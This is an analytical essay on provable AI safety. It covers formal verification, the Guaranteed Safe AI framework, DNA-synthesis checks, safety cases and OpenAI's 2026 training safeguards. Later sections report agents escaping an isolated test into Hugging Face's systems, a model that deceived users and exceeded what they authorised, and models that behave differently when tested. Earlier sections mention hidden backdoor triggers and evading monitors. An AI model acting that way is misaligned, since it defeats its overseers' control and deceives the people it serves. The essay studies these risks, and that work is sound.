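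A sceptical commenter predicted this outcome for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because the ranges grow enormously even for tiny networks on toy problems. The commenter also raised the problem of rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,010. This order can vary between runs of a large model. The commenter thought an attacker who controlled the order throughout could push the model into dangerous behaviour, and a worst-case proof would have to cover that attacker.

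Omohundro answered that ranges can include rounding errors and that better methods track how variables depend on one another. This is true, but the commenter pointed out that tracking every dependence takes exponential time. Even with a tight bound, nobody can say which ranges of the network's outputs, which are token probabilities, amount to harmful advice. Engineers could verify the aircraft collision-avoidance networks because they had only 300 neurons and five possible answers, and it was clear which answers were wrong in which situations.

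Checking the output avoids both difficulties if the output is a plan for a machine with an exact specification, such as a route for the warehouse cart.

Some researchers still expect formal methods to work on the models themselves. *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announces a talk by Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois on certifying that models write secure code and on certifying the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation. One method uses the probabilities of whole answers and needs no intervals. Suppose a verifier checks the most likely answers to a prompt until they account for 95% of the total probability, and finds that answers with a combined probability of 2% break a rule. The model's chance of breaking the rule on this prompt must be between 2% and 7%. This bound is valid only for that prompt, and an attacker can write a different one.

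### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Three months before Omohundro stated his rule, he and 16 other researchers, including Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published a broader plan. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure about. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that the AI meets the specification within the world model. For the cart, these are the model of its brakes and floor, the rule about the painted line, and the checker.

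The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input or a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. The framework also allows estimates that would approach such a limit with enough computing time. This standard is weaker than Omohundro's rule because the estimate may still be too low when the computer stops. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

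| Component | A low level | A middle level | The top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want in every context |
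| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a proven bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the search may stop early, but the verifier can calculate how much the search left uncovered. Automated attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which developers commonly use before a release, reach only level 4. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also give a model a hidden trigger that is as hard to find as a cryptographic key.

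The guarantee can never be more reliable than the world model. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, this lower bound is 96% after an hour but only 42% after a day.

For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. They also want a monitor that detects when the world stops matching the model, and a trustworthy backup for systems that can't simply be switched off. These proposals apply the time limit and fallback used in searches to whole deployments.

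Critics say that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that such an AI would itself show that accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a model good enough for an attacker to find one working plan need not cover every plan, as a defender's model must. The AI's model may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

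### Proofs about bridges and other physical things

Dickson's essay responded to this framework and the 2023 paper, and listed five limitations. The most basic is that proofs are about symbols. He expected guarantees about the physical world to cover only rough approximations over short periods. Engineers for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a formal tool to look for errors in the landing computer's design, but they had no proof about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

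Omohundro pointed to the world's five million bridges, some of which have stood for centuries. Engineers design bridges using rules based on physics and experiments. An AI could translate these rules into a formal language and prove that a new design follows them, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. Theory has made bridges safer. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade.

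Some guarantees about physical systems hold indefinitely. A mass on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy E, so its distance from the centre never exceeds √(2E/k), where k is the stiffness of the spring. If E is 1 joule and k is 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres. Omohundro used this example to show that we can prove how a system will behave without simulating every moment. Another participant doubted that anyone would find such a convenient law for a mind built from neural networks.

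A more serious weakness of the bridge argument is that design rules work because designers want the bridge to stand. One commenter pointed out that a hostile designer could search for a bridge that follows every rule and still falls down, and the proof would then certify it.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State shows the kind of gap in design rules that such a design might exploit. Its engineers meant well, but like others in 1940 they treated wind mainly as a steady sideways push. Four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles per hour (64 km/h) made the deck twist until it broke. The bridge could have been correctly proven to follow the rules of its time and still have collapsed.

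Omohundro agreed that today's engineering rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful AI. He had claimed only that formal versions would be at least as good as current practice. He wanted a proof against a hostile designer to cover everything the designer could do and rule out whole regions of possible actions at once. But such a proof needs a model that includes the twisting. Until engineers have that model, it is safer to restrict an untrusted AI to types of bridge that people understand well.

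Work on simpler objects has been slow. In July 2024 Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the framework, proposed designing a mechanical lock and proving that nobody can pick it. A researcher who had declined to co-author the framework paper bet Goldhaber that this wouldn't succeed by the end of 2026. Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project seemed to have started.

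Dickson also thought help from AI would come too late. He granted that AI would get better at finding proofs, but expected models and specifications to remain the bottleneck until AI far surpassed human experts. Omohundro cited specialists who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. The optimism about proofs was largely justified, since agents can now complete some software proofs for less than a dollar. But the specifications behind such proofs are still often wrong, as Dickson feared.

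Dickson also pointed out that it is hard to confirm that a product matches its certificate. The buyer of a machine can't easily tell whether its wiring matches the proven design, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering. He concluded that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections. Omohundro proposed tamper-sensing hardware and secure records of each component's history, which would reduce the need for inspections but add cryptographic and physical assumptions. Proof-carrying code largely avoids the problem because the kernel runs the same program it has just checked.

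One commenter objected that Dickson was attacking a demand for certainty, although the framework also accepts limits on probability. Dickson replied that only limits very close to zero are interesting when someone is trying to cause harm. Arithmetic supports him. If a chatbot's safeguards fail at random on one attempt in 100,000, an attacker who makes 100,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A developer who relies on the bounded-harm reading therefore has to limit the number of attempts as well as each attempt's chance of success.

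### Harmless DNA or signed DNA

The two remaining limitations are that the most serious threats are too complex to model and that nobody can collect the data such models would need. Dickson's main example, taken from the framework paper, is a hypothetical AI that checks orders for DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material from a written sequence. The AI would use a model of how molecules cause disease to verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit.

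Dickson argued that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to people is to simulate it in an entire human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be just as hard to get. In 2024 Google scientists finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took 1.4 petabytes, so a complete brain in the same detail would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

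Dalrymple and colleagues don't require exact models. They would describe people by a set of possible behaviours and verify the specification for each one, much as the Munich software did with other drivers. This works for traffic because drivers can make only a limited range of movements in three seconds. For an unfamiliar DNA sequence, the set of possible effects would be so wide that a cautious verifier would reject almost everything.

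In 2024 anyone could buy a DNA synthesiser for a few thousand dollars, with no controls on what it made, and the smallpox genome was public. Omohundro suggested simplifying the machine's task to checking a signature. It would make a sequence only if a governing body had signed it as safe, and the hardware would make this check impossible to bypass.

| Rule for the machine | What someone has to prove | What stays unproven |
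|---|---|---|
| Make only harmless sequences | The sequence can't cause serious harm in any use | Nothing, if such a proof existed |
| Refuse certain pathogens | The machine recognises everything on a list | Whether other sequences are harmless |
| Make only signed sequences | The machine can't work without a valid signature | Whether the people who signed were right |

The framework paper proposes both the ambitious check and machines that refuse certain pathogens, so its critics and defenders were partly arguing about different proposals. Dickson was right that nobody can build a machine that performs the ambitious check. But society could make DNA synthesis much safer without one, and a signature check could realistically be proven correct, under the same assumptions about cryptography and tampering that apply to any provable contract.

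Requiring signatures leaves a committee to judge which sequences are safe to make. There are about 2.6 × 10^120 possible sequences of 200 letters, so the committee can't approve them all in advance and researchers would have to submit their orders. If the committee signs a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, as the proof allows, and if the committee is too cautious, it will delay vaccines. The researcher who bet against the lock posed this problem as an exercise in writing a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking a leading biosecurity scientist's work.

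### Harm to systems that nobody has specified

A similar problem arises in software. One commenter, a strong supporter of proof-carrying code, agreed that a program could come with a proof that it does its job and resists attack. But suppose the program also sends an old database server on the internet a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might contact, including any undiscovered bugs.

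Omohundro's approach requires a server's owners to prove that it handles every possible request safely. If they succeed, it doesn't matter who sends the requests or why. This is a good answer to the commenter's example because the proof concerns one known program instead of the whole internet. It also explains why Omohundro described his aim as protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, rather than proving that an AI is harmless.

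The drawback is that all the vulnerable systems have to be replaced, and the old ones remain exposed until then. Omohundro expected this transition to be very hard and possibly deadly. The approach can't be used in biology, because nobody can redesign the human body to tolerate every virus, so the checks have to stay on the machines that make the DNA.

Protecting existing infrastructure also doesn't stop an AI from building its own. Another commenter imagined an AI setting up factories underground or in space, beyond the reach of any proven machine. Omohundro said this problem could be huge. The stable futures he had in mind require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that would be the most dangerous.

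### Competition and the cost of waiting

The commenter who had criticised interval bounds also predicted that checking every potentially dangerous action would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. They expected companies that skipped the proofs to have faster and more useful products.

Refusals can add up over a long task. Suppose an agent needs 100 actions to complete a task and has a 99% chance of supplying an acceptable proof for each one. If the failures are independent, it completes only 37% of its tasks without a refusal. A competitor without a checker would complete far more, although some of its actions might be harmful.

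Dalrymple and colleagues argued that the costs would fall over time because developers could reuse specifications and verification tools, whereas they have to repeat an expensive set of tests for each new model. The checked-actions reading makes this more plausible, because a new model can use the old checker without anyone having to prove anything about the network. Savings are likely where developers must check many systems for the same property, such as whether a program stays within its memory, but much less likely for an office assistant whose next task may be unlike any before it.

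A sensible policy would therefore require proofs only for a short list of actions that could do severe damage. That would accept the commenter's point about all potentially dangerous uses while keeping the protection where it matters most. Someone would still have to write the list, and an agent might combine several permitted actions into a harmful one.

Withholding a useful system also does harm, because the people it would help or replace haven't been proven safe either, and nobody requires them to be. Suppose doctors miss a certain disease in 5% of patients who have it and a language model misses it in 3%. For a million such patients, refusing to use the model until someone proves it safe would mean 20,000 more missed cases.

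Omohundro's main reply to arguments from current practice was that such practice works reasonably well against human adversaries but won't withstand powerful AI. His reply is convincing where attacks are possible. Because doctors make different mistakes, a trick that fools one may not fool the next, but a prompt that fools a model may work on every copy of it. Average error rates are a fair test for a model whose suggestions a doctor reviews, but a poor one for a model that controls a hospital's drug pumps and reads messages from outside.

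A system may also lack a proof because its specification was badly chosen. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that the properties people choose to prove will rarely match the ones they need, so a harmless system can fail a specification that is too cautious. The author still gave the strategy of Tegmark and Omohundro about a 50% chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the whole world required it.

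### The evidence that developers provide

When the leading companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, the attempts to misuse it and the safeguards added. These reports can reveal serious faults, but they contain no proven limit on harm. The aviation figures on testing time also apply here. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, described how models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more of the same tests won't correct the estimate of how it behaves in real use.

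Companies have begun to borrow a different kind of evidence, the safety case, from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use such arguments to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. By 2025, some developers had made limited promises of this kind. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment to make an affirmative case that identifies the risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them.

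A safety case can include a mathematical proof, but it can also rest on tests and expert judgement. For example, a company might argue that its model can't steal data because the model has never tried to in tests, a monitor would notice an attempt, and the computer has no internet connection. Engineers could perhaps prove part of the last claim. The other two would still rest on evidence, and a clever model might use the same trick to defeat both the monitor and the isolation.

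Omohundro's rule refers to exposing the public, which suggests that the danger starts when a product is released. Bayesian Investor objected in 2023 that training a network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it, and that a sufficiently intelligent network could act during training. In July 2026, without any product release, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

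In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. The company also aims to issue a monitoring alert within 30 minutes after a concern comes up. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

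This follows Omohundro's pattern, with an investigation in place of the search and a pause as the fallback path. It also treats "unknown" as "unsafe", as the cart does. But the cart's safety depends on how far it can travel before it brakes, and an agent's safety similarly depends on what it can do before it is paused. The two deadlines allow an hour, in which an agent that takes one action per second could take 3,600 actions. The pause protects people only if everything the agent can do in that time is reversible. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

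On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour.

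卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed procedure:

1. The training team argues that its training methods, its isolation of the model and its monitoring are adequate.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety. Any one of them can veto the run.
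4. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, all the affected runs have to pause.

The pause in the last step improves on a report that a company writes once and files away, because it makes permission to run the model depend on the assumptions behind that permission. The dissenting report should help identify missing assumptions, which a proof checker can't find. However, the people with vetoes work for the company that wants the model. Internal oversight bodies would have access to the safety cases, but the procedure as described gives no outside body a veto.

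By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company no longer relies on isolation alone and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from there to the public. Teams of its strongest models also keep trying to break out of the isolated systems. During research, the company depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. As a model gets wider access, the company depends more on the model's alignment (whether it does what people intend) and on controls around it. So at release, when the rule would require a proof, the argument for safety depends more on alignment, which nobody knows how to prove.

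Tests can still justify withholding a model, and a single well-documented failure can be enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi relays OpenAI's reasons for cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September: the model deceived users about its actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. No number of successful tests would amount to the proof that Omohundro wants before a release, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without such proof.

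Outside rules haven't closed this gap. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers released models and some internal uses where a model might get round human oversight. It describes how the company assesses and reduces risks, which is a much weaker requirement than proving a limit on them.

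A company that sets itself stricter requirements than its competitors puts itself at a disadvantage. thezvi also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, OpenAI has proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has left open where the threshold would lie and what a developer would have to show to pass it.
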